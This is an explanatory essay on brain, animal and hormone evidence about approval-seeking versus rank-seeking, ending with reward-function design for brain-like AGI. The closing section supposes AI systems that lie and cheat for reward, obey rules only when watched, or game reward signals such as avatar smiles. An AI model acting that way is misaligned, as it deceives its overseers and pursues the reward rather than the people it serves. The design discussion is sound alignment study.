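Researchers have to vary what someone else gets to find out whether the striatum also responds to comparison. Fliessbach and colleagues put pairs of men in neighbouring scanners and paid them for estimating numbers of dots (*Social comparison affects reward-related brain activity in the human ventral striatum*, 2007). The response in a man's ventral striatum varied with how much his partner earned.

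The team later added 32 women to the 32 men. *Neural responses to advantageous and disadvantageous inequity* (Fliessbach, Phillipps and colleagues, 2012) used this larger sample to compare rounds in which both players answered correctly and the participant earned about €60. A computer randomly set the partner's earnings at about €120, €60 or €30. The ventral striatum was less active when the partner earned €120 than when both earned €60, but it showed no such drop when the partner earned €30. Months later, on a scale from −5 to +5, participants gave equal pay an average rating of 4.0 and earning half as much as the partner an average of 1.3.

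If people simply disliked inequality, activity should have dropped whichever partner earned more. But the observed drop does not show that the participants were like Ben, because someone who minds being behind but gains nothing from being ahead would show it too.

Other experiments suggest that being ahead can be rewarding too. *The envious brain* (2010) reports that when people lost money, learning that someone else had lost more could raise activity in the ventral striatum to about the level seen with actual gains.

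Under the relative reward, a person who loses 2 while another loses 5 gets −2 + 5λ, which is positive if λ is above 0.4.

A less competitive explanation is that people may just be relieved, because hearing that someone lost more also tells them how much they could have lost themselves. In *Medial prefrontal cortex and striatum mediate the influence of social comparison*, Bault, Joffily and colleagues (2011) had participants choose between two lotteries. Participants then saw what the other lottery would have paid in private rounds, and the result of another person's chosen lottery in social rounds. The striatum was more active when participants won more than the other person.

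Takahashi and colleagues (2009) studied envy and schadenfreude in *When your gain is my pain and your pain is my gain*. According to Pink Tentacle's *Brain thinks your pain my gain and vice versa* (2009), 19 students read about the successes and misfortunes of fictional students. Participants felt more envy, and their anterior cingulate cortex was more active, when a character was better off in ways that mattered to them. They felt more schadenfreude, and their striatum was more active, when misfortune happened to characters they envied. People with a stronger cingulate response to the characters' successes also had a stronger striatal response to their misfortunes.

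In *Your brain on schadenfreude or not*, the science journalist Sharon Begley doubted the study's statistics and linked it to an error that Ed Vul and colleagues had found in many imaging papers. Researchers search thousands of voxels for the ones that correlate best with a feeling, then report how strong the correlation is in those same voxels. Some of these voxels rank highest by luck, so the reported figure is too high. This criticism affects the size of the correlations more than the simpler finding that the striatum responds to an envied person's misfortune.

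Even that finding could reflect spite instead of a wish for rank, since people may see those they envy as enemies. By contrast, *Social Closeness and Reward Sensitivity Enhance Corticostriatal Function* reports that the ventral striatum was more active when participants shared winnings with a friend than with a stranger. But sharing leaves neither person ahead, so a better test would be whether a participant's striatum still responds this way when a friend wins more than the participant does.

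### Threats to a person's rank

Caroline Zink and colleagues (2008) studied rank directly. They had 72 people play a computer game for money at the US National Institute of Mental Health (NIMH), according to NIMH's *Human Brain Appears “Hard-Wired” for Hierarchy*. The researchers gave each participant a rank, supposedly based on skill, and showed them the pictures and scores of one better and one worse player, both simulated. Participants knew that the other players' scores could not affect their own winnings, and the researchers told them to ignore those scores.

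The ventral striatum responded as strongly to a possible change in rank as to money. When participants could move up or down the hierarchy, regions involved in emotion and in working out other people's intentions also became active. The participants who felt happiest at the top of this unstable hierarchy also showed the strongest response in areas associated with emotional pain when a result threatened to move them down.

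This is good evidence that people care about rank even when no money depends on it. It is weaker evidence that they find high rank rewarding, because the ventral striatum responded to the prospect of falling in rank as well as rising. NIMH describes this region as signalling an event's importance, and a threat can be important without being pleasant. Anna might also have cared about the ranks because she would have believed that they showed the researchers how skilled she was.

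The word "hard-wired" in the title goes beyond the evidence, because the participants, like the students in Rennes and Lyon, could have learned to care about rank. A chess player's brain may respond at once to a threatened checkmate, even though the player had to learn chess.

### Praise for oneself and praise for a stranger

Meshi, Morawetz and Heekeren (2013), in *Nucleus accumbens response to gains in reputation for the self*, came closer to Anna and Ben's situation because they also showed each participant praise for someone else. They filmed 31 people answering questions about their lives, such as what they were proudest of. They told participants that ten reviewers (who did not exist) would watch the video and choose words to describe them. About three weeks later, each participant lay in a scanner and saw either their own photograph or a stranger's, followed by a word such as "honest"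 or "intelligent".

After the scan, participants rated how desirable each word was, and the researchers divided the words into a very flattering half and a mildly flattering half. They then compared how much more the brain responded to very flattering words than to mildly flattering ones when the words described the participant and when they described the stranger. In the ventral striatum, this difference was greater for words about the participant.

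It may sound as if these people wanted more praise than the stranger. But the researchers did the subtraction for another reason. Pleasant words might activate the striatum whoever they describe, and subtracting the response to the stranger's words removes that effect. Three people with quite different motives could get the same score, as these invented figures show:

| Person | Response to extra praise for oneself | Response to extra praise for the stranger | Score after subtraction |
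|---|---|---|---|
| Anna, who cares only about her own praise | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Ben, who wants more praise than the stranger | 3 | −1 | 4 |
| Someone who is pleased for the stranger | 5 | 1 | 4 |

The response to the stranger's praise would tell them apart, but the score combines it with the response to their own.

Meshi and colleagues tested whether the score predicted how heavily participants used Facebook. The correlation was 0.40 in the left accumbens but only 0.11 in the right, which could easily have been chance. The response to praise of the participants themselves, without the subtraction, did not predict Facebook use. Heavy users may therefore differ from light users partly in how they respond to praise of other people, but a sample of 31 provides only weak evidence for this. Participants who scored higher on a narcissism questionnaire used Facebook more, but narcissism scores did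 not help to explain the response in the accumbens.

In the 2008 experiment on praise and money, participants also saw words about other people. Wake and Izuma (2017) reanalyzed the data in *A common neural code for social and monetary rewards*, comparing patterns of activity across voxels instead of only checking whether a region was active. In all four parts of the striatum they examined, the pattern for strong praise of oneself resembled the pattern for faint praise of someone else. They suggest that participants may have enjoyed seeing others get faint praise because it raised their own relative standing.

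If so, many of the participants were a little like Ben. But Wake and Izuma call the idea speculative, and the pattern for faint praise of others was consistent across scanning runs in only two of the four areas. The misfortune was also very mild, since it was only faint praise for a stranger.

### Succeeding and doing better than others

Lindner, Rudorf and colleagues (2015), in *Neural patterns underlying social comparisons of personal performance*, separated absolute from relative success by reporting them one after the other. Thirty medical students answered 100 questions in a scanner. After each answer, they learned whether they were right, and then what percentage of 20 other medical students had been right.

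At this second stage, the ventral striatum was more active when the student had answered correctly. Among correct answers, the response was stronger when more of the other students had been wrong. Among wrong answers, it did not vary significantly with how many others had been right. The students seem to have enjoyed being ahead, and enjoyed it more when the margin was larger, as expected from the relative reward.

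However, the percentage of others who were wrong also measures how hard the question was. Lindner and colleagues used it for both purposes, and tried to separate the two by allowing for difficulty when students answered and when they saw their own result. But the students learned the exact percentage only afterwards, and a student with no wish to beat anyone could have been pleased then to learn she had solved a hard problem. Researchers could avoid this by telling students in advance how hard each question was and then reporting one particular classmate's score.

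*Blend in or stand out* describes an experiment that comes closer to separating approval from comparison. In a brain-scanning task, participants and a rival both gave advice to a client. The ventral striatum was more active when participants learned that they had been more accurate than the rival, and also when they later learned that the client had chosen them. Being chosen looks like approval, but the client was choosing between the two advisers, so it also meant beating the rival. If the client could have hired both, the researchers could have checked whether participants enjoyed being hired less when the rival was hired too.

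### Many rewards in one region

The striatum responds to money, praise, a rival's failure and a possible change of rank. *Upward and downward comparisons across monetary and status domains*, a meta-analysis, found that the right striatum was active when people compared favourably with others in either money or status. Saxe and Haushofer (2008), in *For Love or Money*, describe the praise and hierarchy experiments as evidence of a common reward signal for money, praise and status.

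Different motives can produce a common brain signal. Hunger and sexual desire, for example, are separate innate drives, but both are linked to activity in the accumbens. Meshi and colleagues cite research in which the accumbens response to pictures of food predicted how much people ate, and the response to sexual pictures predicted sexual desire.

In Byrnes's model, the striatum belongs to the learning system and receives reward signals from the steering system. If one circuit in the hypothalamus rewarded approval and another rewarded rank, both could affect the striatum in the same way. If they did, researchers couldn't tell from striatal activity alone how much each circuit had contributed.

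*Being right, but losing money* illustrates how different rewards can add up in the striatum. Participants gave advice that a partner could ignore. The striatum was more active when participants won money and when their advice was correct. If the partner ignored the advice, activity was about the same whether participants had been right and lost money or been wrong and won it, so one could not tell from the total activity alone which had happened.

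Brain responses to different rewards also overlap less than a map of active regions suggests. Wake and Izuma found that the activity patterns for money and praise correlated at only about 0.07 to 0.11. A computer program trained to recognise winning money could tell strong praise from no praise with 59.9 percent accuracy, compared with 50 percent for guessing. They conclude that a small group of neurons probably responds to both rewards, while most respond to one or the other. *A neuronal reward inequity signal in primate striatum* reports that, in monkeys, mostly different neurons respond to getting less than another monkey and to getting more. These neurons could all lie within one voxel.

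Separate neurons in the striatum would not prove separate drives, either. The striatum learns from experience, so it could come to represent a teacher's praise and a friend's praise differently even if a single drive made both rewarding.

### Different activity in the cortex

Some experiments find more difference in the cortex than in the striatum. In *Better you lose than I do*, pairs played a competitive game. In some rounds, winning earned the participant money, and in others it let them avoid a loss that the opponent then suffered. The right accumbens responded about equally to both kinds of winning. A region at the front of the brain responded more to winning money, while two regions that help people think about other minds responded more when the opponent suffered the loss.

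This may not mean that gaining something and beating someone satisfy different drives. An opponent's loss gives people more reason to think about the opponent, whatever their drive, and people with the same drive can think about very different things. For example, a thirsty hiker looking for a stream and a thirsty tourist trying to read a French menu will use different parts of the cortex.

Comparing people also takes knowledge that enjoying praise does not. Kumaran, Melo and Duzel (2012), in *The Emergence and Representation of Knowledge about Social and Nonsocial Hierarchies*, found that activity in the amygdala tracked how well participants had learned a ranking of people, but not a ranking of objects. So the brain may handle social rank differently from other rankings. But someone can know who outranks whom without wanting to outrank them. For example, a person who plans the seating at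 a royal banquet needs to know every guest's rank, but may not want a higher rank themselves.

### Inferring a motive from a brain region

Meshi and colleagues justify their focus on the accumbens by citing Ariely and Berns, who analyzed 1,351 publications and estimated that if the accumbens is active during a task, there is a 90 percent chance that the task involves reward.

An estimate like this depends on how many of the tasks involve reward. Suppose the accumbens is active in 45 percent of reward tasks and 5 percent of other tasks. If half of all tasks involve reward, activity there means a 90 percent chance that the task involves reward. If only a fifth do, the chance falls to about 69 percent.

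Even if we were sure that a task is rewarding, we wouldn't know what the reward is. Anna and Ben may both be delighted to come first in a test, and if their brains respond equally, we can't use the response to tell them apart. Even simple tasks can contain several rewards. In *The Cerebellum and Striatum in Reward Processing*, participants guessed which of their peers liked them. Someone who guessed correctly that a peer liked them could have enjoyed being liked, being right, or both.

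### Small samples and small groups of neurons

Several of these experiments had very few participants. With 19 people, as in the experiments on praise and envy, a correlation must be above about 0.46 to pass the usual test of statistical significance, so the correlation of 0.43 between admiration and rivalry in the questionnaire research would have failed. An experiment this small can detect a strong response that nearly everybody shares, but it is poorly suited to showing whether the people who respond most to praise also respond most to a rival's failure, which would be more useful for separating the two motives.

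In a sample of 31 people, the correlation between Facebook use and the accumbens response was 0.40, but the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.15 to 0.62. *Neural Correlates of Reward Processing* found no significant difference in 20 people's brain activity between expecting money and expecting a social reward. The two rewards may have similar effects, or the sample may have been too small to reveal a difference.

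More participants would not make the hypothalamus much easier to see. Its volume is roughly one cubic centimetre, or about 37 voxels of 3 millimetres on each side. Byrnes thinks it contains hundreds of small groups of neurons, so a single voxel could cover several groups with different functions. Researchers also usually blur the images to reduce noise. Meshi and colleagues blurred theirs over 6 millimetres, and Fliessbach and colleagues over 8.

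The friend-enemy parameter would be especially hard to detect. Byrnes proposes two opposing groups of neurons, with one becoming more active as the other becomes less active. If both groups lie in the same voxel, their total activity may hardly change when a friend starts to feel like an enemy. The switch may also take only a second or two, while the blood takes several seconds to respond.

The tasks may not activate his proposed circuit strongly. It should respond most to another person's gaze or voice, but people in these experiments mostly looked at words, numbers and photographs. A scan showing no response in the hypothalamus would therefore be weak evidence against either this circuit or a separate one for rank.

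## Evidence from animals, hormones and psychopathy

Approval-seeking and rank-seeking may appear together because they share a mechanism or because the same situations trigger both. Observation alone won't show which explanation is right, but researchers might find out by turning groups of neurons on or off in animals, or by giving people a hormone. If a change shifts the rank motive but not the approval motive, the two are at least partly separate.

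One result of this kind isn't quite enough to show that rank-seeking and approval-seeking depend on separate mechanisms. A weak dose of a drug could affect only the more sensitive of two behaviours even if both depend on the same mechanism. Researchers would ideally find one change that affects only rank-seeking and another that affects only approval-seeking.

The location of the change also matters, because in Byrnes's theory the cortex learns from scratch. Altering it may change a learned desire without changing the innate drive behind it. To learn about innate drives, researchers have to intervene in the hypothalamus or brainstem.

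### Raising and lowering a mouse's rank

Neuroscientists often rank mice with the tube test, in which two mice enter a narrow tube from opposite ends and one forces the other to back out. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2011), in *Bidirectional control of social hierarchy by synaptic efficacy in medial prefrontal cortex*, found that mouse ranks are fairly stable and agree across several measures of dominance. Higher-ranking mice had stronger excitatory inputs to neurons in the medial prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain. Strengthening such connections raised a mouse's rank, and weakening them lowered it. The researchers changed the connections by making the neurons produce particular proteins, according to the review *Mesocorticolimbic circuit mechanisms of social dominance behavior*.

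That method took 12 to 24 hours to work, according to Scientific American, so the team later used light to switch neurons on within moments. Between 80 and 90 percent of the mice then drove back rivals that had beaten them. *History of winning remodels thalamo-PFC circuit to reinforce social dominance* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2017) describes these later experiments. It also reports that strengthening the region's input from the thalamus, a relay deep in the brain, changed a mouse's rank for longer, and that dominance gained in one kind of contest carried over to another. *Molecular and neural control of social hierarchy by forebrain-thalamocortical circuit* (Nelson, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) found that a related circuit grew stronger in high-ranking males and weaker in low-ranking ones.

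An animal can win more contests without wanting rank more, just as a chess player who drinks strong coffee may win more games without wanting the title more. The neurons Zhou and colleagues studied fired in step with a mouse's effort in the tube, so switching them on may just have made the mice push harder.

*Cortical ensembles orchestrate social competition via hypothalamic outputs* (Padilla-Coreano, Batra and colleagues, 2022) came closer to separating two social motives. The researchers trained mice to expect a drink when a tone sounded, then made pairs of cagemates compete for it. Activity in the medial prefrontal cortex predicted which mouse would win about 30 seconds before the contest began. The researchers then used light to stimulate the medial prefrontal cells that connect to the lateral hypothalamus. The nine mice with light-sensitive cells won more drinks and spent less time shoved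 aside, while the light made no such difference to seven control mice.

The stimulation did not change how sociable or anxious the mice were, how much they ate or how hard they worked at other tasks. This weakens the coffee explanation, because the mice didn't try harder at everything. It also suggests that a mouse's competitiveness can rise while its interest in company stays the same.

The mice may still have had no interest in rank. They were competing for a drink, and stimulation might have made them less willing to give way to a rival without making them enjoy having higher rank. They showed no preference for the place where they received the stimulation, though they probably would have if it had felt like winning. Nine mice are also too few to rule out a small change in sociability.

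Padilla-Coreano and colleagues could also tell a mouse's rank from its brain activity, even when the mouse was alone. But they warn that when two mice compete, the activity might reflect the rival's identity and how past meetings had gone, rather than rank itself.

### Mice that work for a fight

Some animals will work for a chance to attack. *Attack Repertoires in Outbred Male CD1-Mice Are Associated with Nucleus Accumbens Neuroligin-2* describes a box in which a male mouse can press a lever to open a door and bring in another male. He gets 12 chances a day. A second lever does nothing, so researchers can check that he isn't pressing at random.

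The hypothalamus contributes to this wish to fight. In one experiment, male mice learned to poke their noses into a port to reach a weaker male they could attack. When researchers silenced a small area of the hypothalamus, the mice sought fights less, and when they stimulated it, the mice sought them sooner. *Independent inhibitory control mechanisms for aggressive motivation and action* (Minakuchi, Guthman and colleagues, 2022) reports that the brain holds back the motivation to attack separately from the attack itself.

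This is better evidence of an innate social motive than the tube test, because it involves the steering system and the animal seeks the experience out. But it's odd behaviour for an animal that only wants to rank highly, since a mouse that has beaten eleven weak strangers gains little standing from beating a twelfth. He may enjoy the attack, the other male's submission, or driving an intruder off. Researchers could distinguish between the first two by giving him one lever that brings in a male who fights back and another that brings in a male who submits at once.

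The review *Dopamine modulation of aggression* reports that dopamine, a chemical involved in motivation and learning, rises in part of the nucleus accumbens when a mouse attacks and wins, and falls when it loses. If victory is rewarding in itself, a mouse could learn to seek contests with any rival it expects to beat. But dopamine also responds to many other rewards, so this measurement has the same weakness as human brain scans.

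The motive to fight also differs from the motive to win contests. Another review, *Prefrontal Cortex and Social Cognition in Mouse and Man*, reports that activating the medial prefrontal cortex makes mice less aggressive, although activating part of that region makes them win the tube test. It also describes a genetic change that makes mice both more dominant and more aggressive. A designer looking for a single "dominance circuit" to leave out of an AGI might therefore find several, with different effects.

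### The need for company

The best candidate for the other half of the comparison is a pair of cell groups in the hypothalamus that Liu, Rahman and colleagues (2025) describe in *A hypothalamic circuit underlying the dynamic control of social homeostasis*. The researchers separated female mice from their sisters for up to five days and then reunited them. The longer a mouse had been alone, the more time she spent with her sister afterwards. An hour together satisfied the need that had built up over five days.

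One group of cells became active when a mouse was alone and quiet when she had company. The other did the reverse. When the researchers switched on the isolation cells in mice that already lived in groups, the mice sought more contact. They also avoided the chamber where the cells had been switched on, which suggests that the cells produce something like loneliness. Switching the cells off in isolated mice made them seek less contact.

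The need that these cells track isn't zero-sum, since two lonely mice can satisfy each other. But seeking company differs from seeking approval. The mice sensed company through touch, and a mouse can huddle against another without caring what the other thinks of her. Byrnes treats loneliness as a separate drive from the one behind Approval Reward, and cites this research as evidence for it.

Nobody seems to have combined these two lines of research. Padilla-Coreano and colleagues checked whether more competitive mice became more sociable, but Liu and colleagues did not test whether lonelier mice became more competitive. Liu and colleagues chose females to keep aggression out of the results, whereas the mice that worked for a fight were all male. Researchers could test this fairly simply by switching on the isolation cells before a tube test. If the results didn't change, that would be good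 evidence that mice have separate systems for company and competition, but not good evidence that they have separate systems for approval and rank.

### Testosterone

People can tell researchers what they want, and they clearly care about others' opinions. Researchers can give some people testosterone and others a placebo, though they can't switch human neurons on and off with light.

Kutlikova, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested something close to the approval motive in *Testosterone eliminates strategic prosocial behavior through impacting choice consistency in healthy males*. They gave 192 men a gel containing either 150 mg of testosterone or none. About two hours later, the men repeatedly chose between two symbols and had to learn which one paid out 75 percent of the time and which paid out 25 percent. They earned money for themselves in some rounds and for a charity in others. Some men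 played in private, and others in front of two women introduced as representatives of a charity.

People usually behave more generously when someone is watching. The researchers expected testosterone to weaken this effect if it makes men seek dominance, and strengthen it if it makes them seek a good reputation. Testosterone eliminated the effect. Men given testosterone still learned which symbol was better and felt just as closely watched, but being watched affected how consistently they acted on what they had learned.

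Perhaps they cared less about impressing the women. But the experiment included no rival, so it couldn't show whether they cared more or less about rank. Each combination of gel and audience also had only about 48 men. Kutlikova and colleagues calculated that their sample was large enough, but they based this partly on effect sizes from earlier research, and small studies tend to exaggerate effects.

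Such exaggeration seems to be common in this field. In *Testosterone Administration Decreases Generosity in the Ultimatum Game*, Zak, Kurzban and colleagues (2009) gave testosterone to 25 men and found them 27 percent less generous to strangers than they were on a placebo. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split some money, and if the other refuses, neither gets anything.

Dreber, Johannesson and colleagues repeated this kind of test with 1,000 men in *Investigating the effects of single-dose intranasal testosterone on economic preferences* (2025). Half received 11 mg of testosterone in a nasal gel, enough to raise the level in the blood by 60 to 80 percent. They offered about 6 cents more out of $10 than the placebo group did, a difference well within the range of chance. All nine main predictions failed. The earlier experiments that reported an effect had 24 to 118 participants.

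One of the nine predictions was that testosterone would make men more eager to compete. The men could choose to earn a fixed rate for each correct answer or to enter a tournament. The share who chose the tournament was 1.9 percentage points higher with testosterone, but the true effect could plausibly range from a 4-point fall to an 8-point rise. The choice is also a poor measure of the rank motive, because someone who expects to win might enter a tournament just for the money.

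In these two experiments, testosterone reduced men's wish to impress an audience but didn't change their willingness to compete. This seems to separate approval-seeking from rank-seeking, but the experiments used different men, doses and ways of giving the hormone. The reduction might also disappear in a trial of 1,000 men, as many other effects have. A better experiment would give the same men both tasks.

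Findings on luxury goods are mixed as well. Nave, Nadler and colleagues (2018) reported that *Single-dose testosterone administration increases men's preference for status goods*. A slightly earlier experiment with 64 men, *The Effect of Testosterone Administration and Digit Ratio (2D:4D) on Implicit Preference*, found no discernible effect on what they said they would pay for such goods. The large trial did not test this. Even a reliable effect would be ambiguous, since someone might buy an expensive watch either to be admired or to outdo a neighbour.

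Testosterone may also affect spite. Wagels, Votinov and colleagues (2018) conclude from a trial with 103 men that testosterone makes men react more strongly to provocation (*Exogenous Testosterone Enhances the Reactivity to Social Provocation in Males*). A man who retaliates more strongly may want revenge without caring who ranks higher.

Natural hormone levels offer weaker evidence, because researchers don't control them. Van der Westhuizen (2013), in *Social Dominance in Relation to other Putative Basic Emotions in Humans*, surveyed 461 South African students and found that wanting social influence was a trait distinct from others such as caring and playfulness. Among men with high testosterone, this trait was stronger in those who had more testosterone relative to cortisol, a stress hormone. But only 106 students gave samples for hormone testing, and the questionnaire had no scale for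 wanting approval.

### Psychopathy

Some people may almost completely lack the approval motive. Psychopathy is a personality pattern that includes little guilt or concern for others. Byrnes, who usually calls it sociopathy, thinks one type comes from unusually low arousal, which would weaken both sympathy and Approval Reward. Hunger and most other drives would keep their normal strength, because arousal doesn't multiply them.

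He uses this to explain why sociopaths readily appeal for pity, a habit that the psychologist Martha Stout considers a warning sign. Most people don't like to look pathetic, even when it would get them what they want, but someone who doesn't care about being admired doesn't mind.

A reader asked Byrnes why sociopaths so often seek dominance or prestige if they have so little Approval Reward. Byrnes answered that they usually have very little desire for prestige, except as a means to something else, but that dominance-seeking comes mainly from another drive, which may be strong in some of them. If he is right, psychopathy is a natural experiment in which the approval motive is weak but one form of rank-seeking can still be present.

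But this is hard to reconcile with Byrnes's own model, in which arousal also multiplies the drive to feel feared, so low arousal should weaken both drives. To keep the conjecture, he would have to say that some sociopaths began with an exceptionally strong drive to feel feared, or that arousal affects that drive less than he first proposed.

Another, simpler explanation needs no special drive. Threats get people money, sex and obedience, and most people hold back partly because they feel sorry for their victims or fear disapproval. Someone with neither restraint would threaten others more often even if he took no pleasure in their fear. Researchers could test between the two explanations by seeing whether psychopathic people still choose intimidation when politeness would work just as well.

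Diagnoses are too broad to test the conjecture. Byrnes thinks antisocial personality disorder, the nearest official diagnosis, covers both people with low arousal and people prone to anger. One reader described having almost no guilt or concern for others but a strong wish to be liked. Byrnes replied that this reader probably did not have low arousal, and might have guilt without noticing it. He may be right, but if everyone who craves approval is judged not to be the relevant kind of sociopath, no case could count against the conjecture. Researchers could avoid this by measuring arousal first, for example from how much people sweat when someone looks them in the eye, and then testing how much they care about approval and dominance.

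Some questionnaires for psychopathic traits include questions about social dominance, so people who score high on them will seem dominant even if the two traits are unrelated. Even without this overlap, a correlation would be weaker evidence than an intervention. People with psychopathic traits have usually had them since childhood, and may have learned to rely on threats because nobody trusted them.

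### A decisive experiment

A decisive experiment would change one candidate drive and measure both motives in the same individuals. Researchers could measure the approval motive by how much a person will pay for a respected observer to think well of them when nobody else's reputation is at stake. They could measure the rank motive with the costly-sabotage test, by how much of their own approval a person will give up to lower an innocent rival's.

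The change would have to last for weeks, because if Ben suddenly stopped enjoying approval, he would probably keep trying to beat his classmates for a while out of habit. If he had only wanted to beat them for the praise, his interest should eventually fade. If he was still paying to sabotage them months after losing interest in praise, his wish for rank would probably have another source. Researchers would also need to check his appetite and energy, since a drug that made him listless would weaken both motives whether or not they were related.

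A second group would need the opposite treatment, one that weakens the drive researchers suspect of producing the rank motive. If people in that group stopped sabotaging rivals but still paid to have others think well of them, the case for two separate drives would be strong.

No one could run this experiment on people today, because no one has found the neurons to target. Animals are easier to work with, but it is hard to know whether a mouse cares about approval. Dogs might be a better choice, because many will work for their owner's praise. Researchers could give a dog a pedal that stopped its owner from praising another dog but also reduced the praise it received itself. They would have to make sure that praising the other dog didn't take up time the owner could spend on the first, or a dog that only wanted more attention would press the pedal too.

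The strongest version of this test would remove the approval drive from birth. If the animals still accepted a loss to lower a rival's rank, they could not have learned to do so through approval. They might still have learned that rank brings food, so they would need to grow up in groups where rank brought no advantage.

### Whether a map of the brain's wiring would help

A connectome, a complete map of the connections between a brain's neurons, could help researchers find where to intervene. Byrnes wants to trace the brain's built-in face detector to its targets, and a connectome would show all of those targets at once. Researchers could then look for cells that receive signals about another person's pleasure and other cells that receive signals about another person's fear. If the same cells received both, approval and the enjoyment of submission would be harder to separate.

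Comparing several people's connectomes might also help distinguish innate from learned wiring. Connections that genes specify should look much alike in everyone, while those learned from experience should vary more.

But a wiring map would show the isolation cells as one cluster among many in the hypothalamus, without showing what they do. Liu and colleagues found the cells by watching which neurons became active when a mouse was alone, and had to switch the cells on to learn that the feeling was unpleasant.

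A connectome would be even less useful for finding a wish to outrank others. If it showed no innate circuit for comparing two people's standing, the cortex could still compare them using learned concepts. The connectome might show the connections that store this habit of comparing, but researchers would have to know how to read them, and would still need an experiment to find out which reward had trained it.

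## Writing a reward function with approval and no comparison

A brain-like AGI would have only the innate drives that its programmers gave it, so they could leave out a drive for rank without finding the circuit for it in the human brain. But in *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien* (2025), Byrnes argues that this kind of AGI will also have no Approval Reward unless someone deliberately writes it in, and that nobody yet knows how to do that.

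Human Approval Reward responds to thoughts, such as imagining a friend's disapproval, as well as to actions. To copy it, programmers need a reward function that can detect some of the AGI's thoughts about people. A button that rewards only visible behavior would not be enough. Suppose a programmer secretly watches a robot and presses the button whenever it follows a rule. Byrnes thinks the robot would come to want people to notice it following rules, and would willingly break them when unseen.

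Byrnes sketches such a design in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*. He imagines that a team has built a powerful brain-like AGI that lies and cheats whenever this brings reward, and that the team asks him what code to write instead.

### The steps of the design

The AGI first needs concepts of human feelings, with labels that the reward function can read. It will form many concepts from experience, but they will be unlabeled. One pattern of activity might represent someone's delight and another rain, and the reward function would have no information about which was which.

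Byrnes considers three ways to attach the labels. Programmers could give the AGI feelings of its own and train predictors on them, as he thinks the brain does. They could let it watch huge numbers of videos until it had formed concepts of emotions, then use interpretability methods to find those concepts inside the AGI and label them. Or they could write the concepts by hand, which he guesses makes little sense. The AGI would still have to learn to connect a handwritten entry for embarrassment with things like blushing and awkward silences before the entry was of any use. All three methods would benefit from a detailed model of human emotions, which nobody has.

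Next, the AGI has to use these concepts when it notices or thinks about people. A label for disappointment would have no effect if the AGI never considered whether anyone was disappointed. Byrnes would use ordinary machine learning to detect faces and voices, have these detectors direct the AGI's attention to the feelings of the person detected, and probably add a small reward for paying attention to people.

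The detectors also influence whom the AGI cares about. It may be as indifferent to some people as most people are to bacteria if the detectors are too narrow, or spend resources on the welfare of teddy bears if they are too broad. Byrnes would tune them to people and not to animals, because the AGI would care what people want, and most people want animals treated well when this requires no sacrifice from them.

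Programmers then choose whose approval counts, whereas parents can't choose which older teenagers their children look up to. Videos could teach the AGI sympathy but not a desire for approval, because the people in them are not reacting to it. It has to talk with live people to learn that. In Byrnes's example, someone gives it a problem, it solves the problem, and the person says "great!" Software that recognises particular people could make their reactions count for more. In the simplified formula for Byrnes's circuit, reward = D × F × A × P, programmers would do this by setting A, the arousal term, high for those people.

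The design leaves out the drive to feel feared, so other people's submission would not be rewarding in itself. Byrnes would also leave out play, love, lust and loneliness, because he sees basically no use for them in making an AGI safe.

He also suggests always keeping the friend-enemy parameter, F, positive. In an earlier example, a quarrel changed a boss's F from 0.5 to −0.5, so the boss's pleasure gave a reward of −3 instead of 3. If programmers kept F at 0.1 or above, the same quarrel would reduce the reward to 0.6. The AGI would care less about the boss, but it would never enjoy the boss's misery. Schadenfreude Reward and Provocation Reward both require a negative F, so neither would occur.

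The AGI also could not escape disapproval by coming to see its critics as enemies, as people sometimes do, but it could still ignore them or decide they were unimportant.

The reward must also exclude peers' scores. This condition follows from the definitions of the two motives and does not come from Byrnes. Suppose a company runs thirty copies of an AGI as tutors and rewards each for its own pupils' approval minus the average approval the other copies receive. Subtracting that average would bring back the rank motive, even if every copy saw everyone as a friend.

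An exact replica of Byrnes's circuit would meet this condition, because the circuit has no input for a third person. The risk is that engineers might add a comparison, such as a bonus for whichever copy of the AGI gets the best reviews.

One reader of the *Notes* suspected that friendly and hostile reactions share the same underlying processes, and that a more capable system would increasingly resist attempts to separate them. This seems wrong as a claim about the reward function, since programmers can stop a number from going below zero. It is more plausible for learned desires, because an AGI that never enjoys anyone's suffering could still learn that some people get in its way.

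### Recognising spite without feeling it

Byrnes raises a technical objection to his own proposal. According to the theory in *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, people read others' feelings using predictors trained on their own feelings. An AGI whose F was always positive would never feel spite, so its predictor for spite would have nothing to learn from.

The AGI could still know what spite is, because novels are full of it. If Ben hated Clara, the AGI could predict that he would spread rumours about her. But its reward function might have no signal for what Ben was feeling. People also tend to assume that others feel what they would feel in the same situation. If the AGI would be sorry to hear that Clara had failed an exam, it might assume that Ben was sorry too, and try to console him. Ben's laughter would probably correct this mistake, but if he hid his satisfaction, the AGI might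 never notice.

The objection is less serious for Approval Reward than it first appears, because that reward depends on whether the other person seems pleased, and an AGI without spite could still learn to recognise pleasure from its own. It could recognise that Ben was pleased even if it was wrong about why. But Byrnes is concerned more broadly that leaving out any major emotion could distort how the AGI reads people, and nobody knows by how much.

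He suggests three possible solutions. One is to include spite at a very low level. If F could fall to −0.05, for example, the misery of someone with A = 3 and P = −2 would give a reward of 0.3. This is small compared with the 3 that the boss's pleasure gave before the quarrel, but an AGI that found an easy way to make an enemy miserable could collect it repeatedly.

Another option is to allow spite only during training. In Byrnes's theory, desires fade when they stop leading to reward, so a taste for enemies' misfortunes should disappear once F is always positive. But the ability to recognise spite might disappear too, because a predictor that kept learning from an AGI without spite would gradually learn to predict none. Programmers could stop the predictor from learning, but then it might become out of date.

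The third option is to use interpretability to label the concept of spite. The AGI would learn about spite by observing people, and programmers would find the concept and connect it to the reward function, so the AGI would never have to feel spite itself. Byrnes leans towards labelling feelings this way, but he sees a dilemma about whether to keep updating the labels.

Suppose programmers label the concept of a pleased person using videos of smiling faces. Years later, many people talk to the AGI through animated avatars. If the label keeps learning from smiles, the AGI may get a reward for making the avatars smile, whatever their owners feel. If the label stops learning, the AGI's understanding of human pleasure may improve until the old label no longer matches it. Byrnes finds both outcomes intuitively unacceptable. He tentatively thinks programmers who had to choose should mostly keep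 updating the label, as people do.

### What an AGI would lose without spite

Byrnes thinks an AGI without spite would still stand up to bullies if it sympathized with the victims and understood what would stop the bully. For example, a teacher can give a bully detention without enjoying the bully's unhappiness.

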